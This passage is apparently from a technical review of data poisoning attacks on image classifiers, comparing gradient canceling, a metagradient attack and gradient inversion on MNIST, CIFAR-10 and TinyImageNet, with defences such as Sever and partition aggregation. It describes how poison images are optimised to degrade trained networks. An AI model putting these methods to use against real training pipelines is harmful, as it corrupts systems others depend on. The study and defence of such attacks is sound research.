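These results assume that the attacker knows the victim's starting weights, which is unrealistic. When the victim used ten other sets of starting weights, the attack was less effective and its results varied a lot, though it still outperformed label flipping. Some starting weights make a network more prone to misclassifying 1s, so less poison is enough to degrade it. The accuracy of convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, remained unstable even while the loss gap fell smoothly.

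The successful version also omits much of the original attack, since it no longer designs poison points and only chooses which mislabelled images to add. Its advantage over label flipping therefore comes from choosing them well. The evidence is limited to one small network and two digits, with a weak competing attack for comparison.

### Why a small gap should force mistakes

The failed version seems to show that a network can come close to its target and still behave differently. A short calculation, not in the paper, suggests otherwise. Suppose the target gives an image of a 1 the probability p of being a 7, while the current network still reads it as a 1 and so gives 7 a probability below ½. Now label the image as a 7. The cross-entropy loss, which these networks used, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label, so the loss gap on this point is more than

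log p − log ½ = log(2p)

This is 0.59 when p is 0.9, and it approaches 0.69 as p approaches 1. The direct version permits a mislabelled 1 as a point, so the true maximum gap can't fall below about 0.6 while the current network still correctly classifies a 1 that the target confidently misclassifies.

If the target misread most of the 1s, there are two possible explanations. The gap may have levelled off at a value that was still too high, which is easy to miss on a graph because a fall from 20 to 1, say, looks like convergence. Or the search may have missed the largest gap, as it can with logistic regression, making the attacker's figure too low.

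Networks may also make the attacker's early progress misleading. A linear classifier applies the same weights to every image, so training it on an artificial image usually affects how it classifies real digits. A network has more capacity to fit artificial images separately from real ones. This would explain why the gap fell quickly without causing mistakes and why restricting the search to real images helped, but it is a conjecture.

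The restriction makes the search exact, because the attacker can check every candidate. But the gap is then measured only on the candidates, and a network can match its target on all of them and still differ from it on test images. This may have happened with the convolutional networks.

### Gradient canceling

Gradient canceling, the refinement of the KKT attack in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, also applies to neural networks and needs no retraining during the attack. With the target fixed, the attacker looks for poison points that minimize

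½‖g_clean + ρ · g_poison‖²

where g_clean and g_poison are the average loss gradients at the target on the clean and poison points, and ρ is the poisoning ratio. The poison points start as copies of random clean images. Each pass changes all of these images slightly to bring the sum closer to zero, and leaves their labels alone.

A zero gradient at the target means that the target has the lowest loss if the loss is convex, but a network's loss isn't. For a network, it means only that training would have no slope to follow if it started exactly at the target. The victim starts somewhere else, so whether the attack works has to be tested by experiment. Lu, Kamath and Yu did this by retraining each victim from scratch. They used the same random seed for every attack, so their results don't show how much the damage varies between seeds.

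The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with 3% poison. ResNets are deep convolutional networks. TinyImageNet is a dataset of photographs in 200 classes. The two-level attack comes from the same researchers' earlier work. Gradient matching shapes the poison so that its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of a harmful loss.

| Data set and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Target's drop | Gradient canceling | Two-level attack | Gradient matching |
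|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4 | 70.9 | 23.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.0 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1 | 24.8 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

Gradient canceling did the most damage in every row. On ResNet-18 it caused almost two thirds of the target's drop, although 3% poison is far below the reachability threshold for that target. An attacker can therefore gain a lot by aiming at a model they can't fully reach. With as many poison images as clean ones, however, gradient canceling's lead over the two-level attack on ResNet-18 shrank to 1.1 points (18.3 against 17.2).

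The greedy attack was not in this comparison, and neither paper reports both attacks on the same network. Their goals also differed, since Suya and colleagues attacked one class of digits and Lu, Kamath and Yu tried to raise overall error. The results therefore can't show which attack is stronger on networks. Training time is an obvious obstacle to a direct test. With 50,000 clean images, 3% poison is 1,500 points, so the greedy attack would have to train a ResNet-18 1,500 times, or 150 times if it added ten copies of a point per round.

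#### Valid images and defences

The poison images in that table could have pixel values outside the range of the clean images. Lu, Kamath and Yu also tested clipped images on MNIST, and a defence called Sever. It looks for the direction in which the training points' gradients vary most, and removes the points that stand out most along it. The drops in accuracy at 3% poison were:

| Model | No clipping | No clipping, with Sever | Clipped | Clipped, with Sever |
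|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.8 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Three-layer network | 6.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Convolutional network | 9.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

(The paper gives both 22.8 and 23.0 for the same unclipped attack on logistic regression.)

Clipping removed between 39% and 51% of the damage. On the three-layer network with clipping, gradient canceling did 3.3 points of damage, only slightly more than the 2.8 from gradient matching. The Sever defence removed over 40% of the damage from unclipped images but at most 30% from clipped ones, probably because clipped images stand out less. Sever also worked less well against larger amounts of poison. With 10% unclipped poison, the logistic regression still lost 59.8 points, compared with 63.8 without the defence.

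Another defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so each poison point can affect only one vote. Against 0.8% poison, one version reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss from 2.8 points to 1.7. But the defence lowered clean accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%, a larger drop than the attack caused in the undefended network.

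### A stronger attack without a target

Clipping may matter even more on CIFAR-10. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) let an attacker replace 1,000 of 40,000 training images but required every pixel to stay in the valid range. Gradient canceling then lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The paper's own attack, which works directly on the two-level problem without a target model, lowered it from 92% to 78%.

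Engstrom and colleagues compute how a small change to each poison image would affect the trained network's loss by working backward through every step of training. Storing every step would take too much memory, so they save a few checkpoints and rerun the training between them. Ordinary training also tends to give infinite or useless gradients, so they adjust the network, for example by scaling down its final output, to make its behaviour change more smoothly with the data. A real attacker can't choose the victim's network, but the same poison still lowered the accuracy of an unadjusted one from 92.8% to 82.6%.

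Attacks that steer towards a target model outperformed gradient attacks on the two-level problem when the classifier was convex. For neural networks, however, the best evidence now favours optimizing the two-level problem directly, at least if the attacker wants to raise overall error and has enough computing power.

The size of the gap is less certain. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the smaller drops in their comparison to their limit on pixel values, but they also used a different network and training procedure. Their attack could also change the labels, even to mixtures of classes, while Lu, Kamath and Yu had adjusted only the images. If gradient canceling could adjust only the images in this comparison too, the labels may account for some of the gap. Replacing images instead of adding them probably matters little, because in tests on MNIST it changed gradient canceling's results by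 at most 0.25 points.

### Aiming at a gradient

An attacker who can see the victim's weights during training doesn't have to predict where training will end. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies such an attacker, who can also add new points to every batch. At each step, the attacker chooses a harmful gradient, such as one that increases the network's loss, and searches for images that produce a similar gradient. The match is only approximate, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values and a network usually has far more weights.

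With as little as 1% poison, this attack reduced networks to random guessing. Like the greedy attack, it responds to the current model in each round, but it uses the victim's actual model instead of a copy the attacker trains beforehand, so unknown starting weights and batch order are no longer a problem. Bouaziz and colleagues present their result as a worst case because the attacker needs much more access, enough to watch the training as it happens and keep supplying data.

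### Target models as a measure of difficulty

Target models are also useful in defence. Xu and colleagues use them to predict which test images are hard to poison. The attacks they study slightly change 1% of the training images and keep the correct labels. Success rates varied widely across 900 combinations of a CIFAR-10 plane and a wrong class, with eight runs each. The average was 78.9%, but the attack succeeded every time for 58.7% of the combinations and in fewer than 40% of runs for 17.4%.

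Besides the reachability threshold τ, they use the size of the gradient step that creates the target. If w stands for the clean weights and g for the gradient of the loss on the test image with the wrong label, this size is

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the model with weights w − ηg puts the image in the wrong class

No attack tries to produce the target itself, but a larger δ should mean a harder attack. In a comparison of the hardest and easiest wrong classes for each of the ten true classes, the average δ was higher for the harder class in eight cases and lower for cats and horses. But the individual values overlap heavily. For planes, the average was 0.119 for the harder class and 0.105 for the easier one, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030, so δ only weakly predicts the difficulty for any single image. Also, δ is a step size. The weights move a distance of δ times the length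 of g, so two images with the same δ can need changes of different sizes.

The estimate is quick to compute. For one image and one trained network, computing δ for all nine wrong classes took 1.3 seconds, while training a network from scratch for an attack took up to an hour and 40 minutes.

A simpler measure, which needs no target model, is the share of correct predictions for an image over many clean training runs, counted after every pass through the data. For planes, attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 93.8% on the 50 with the lowest. Unlike δ, this score can't distinguish between wrong classes. It was also unreliable on TinyImageNet. For one wrong class, gradient matching succeeded more often on the images with the highest scores (65.6%) than on those with the lowest (25.0%). Xu and colleagues say that predictions during training were too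 erratic to be useful because there were only 500 training images per class.
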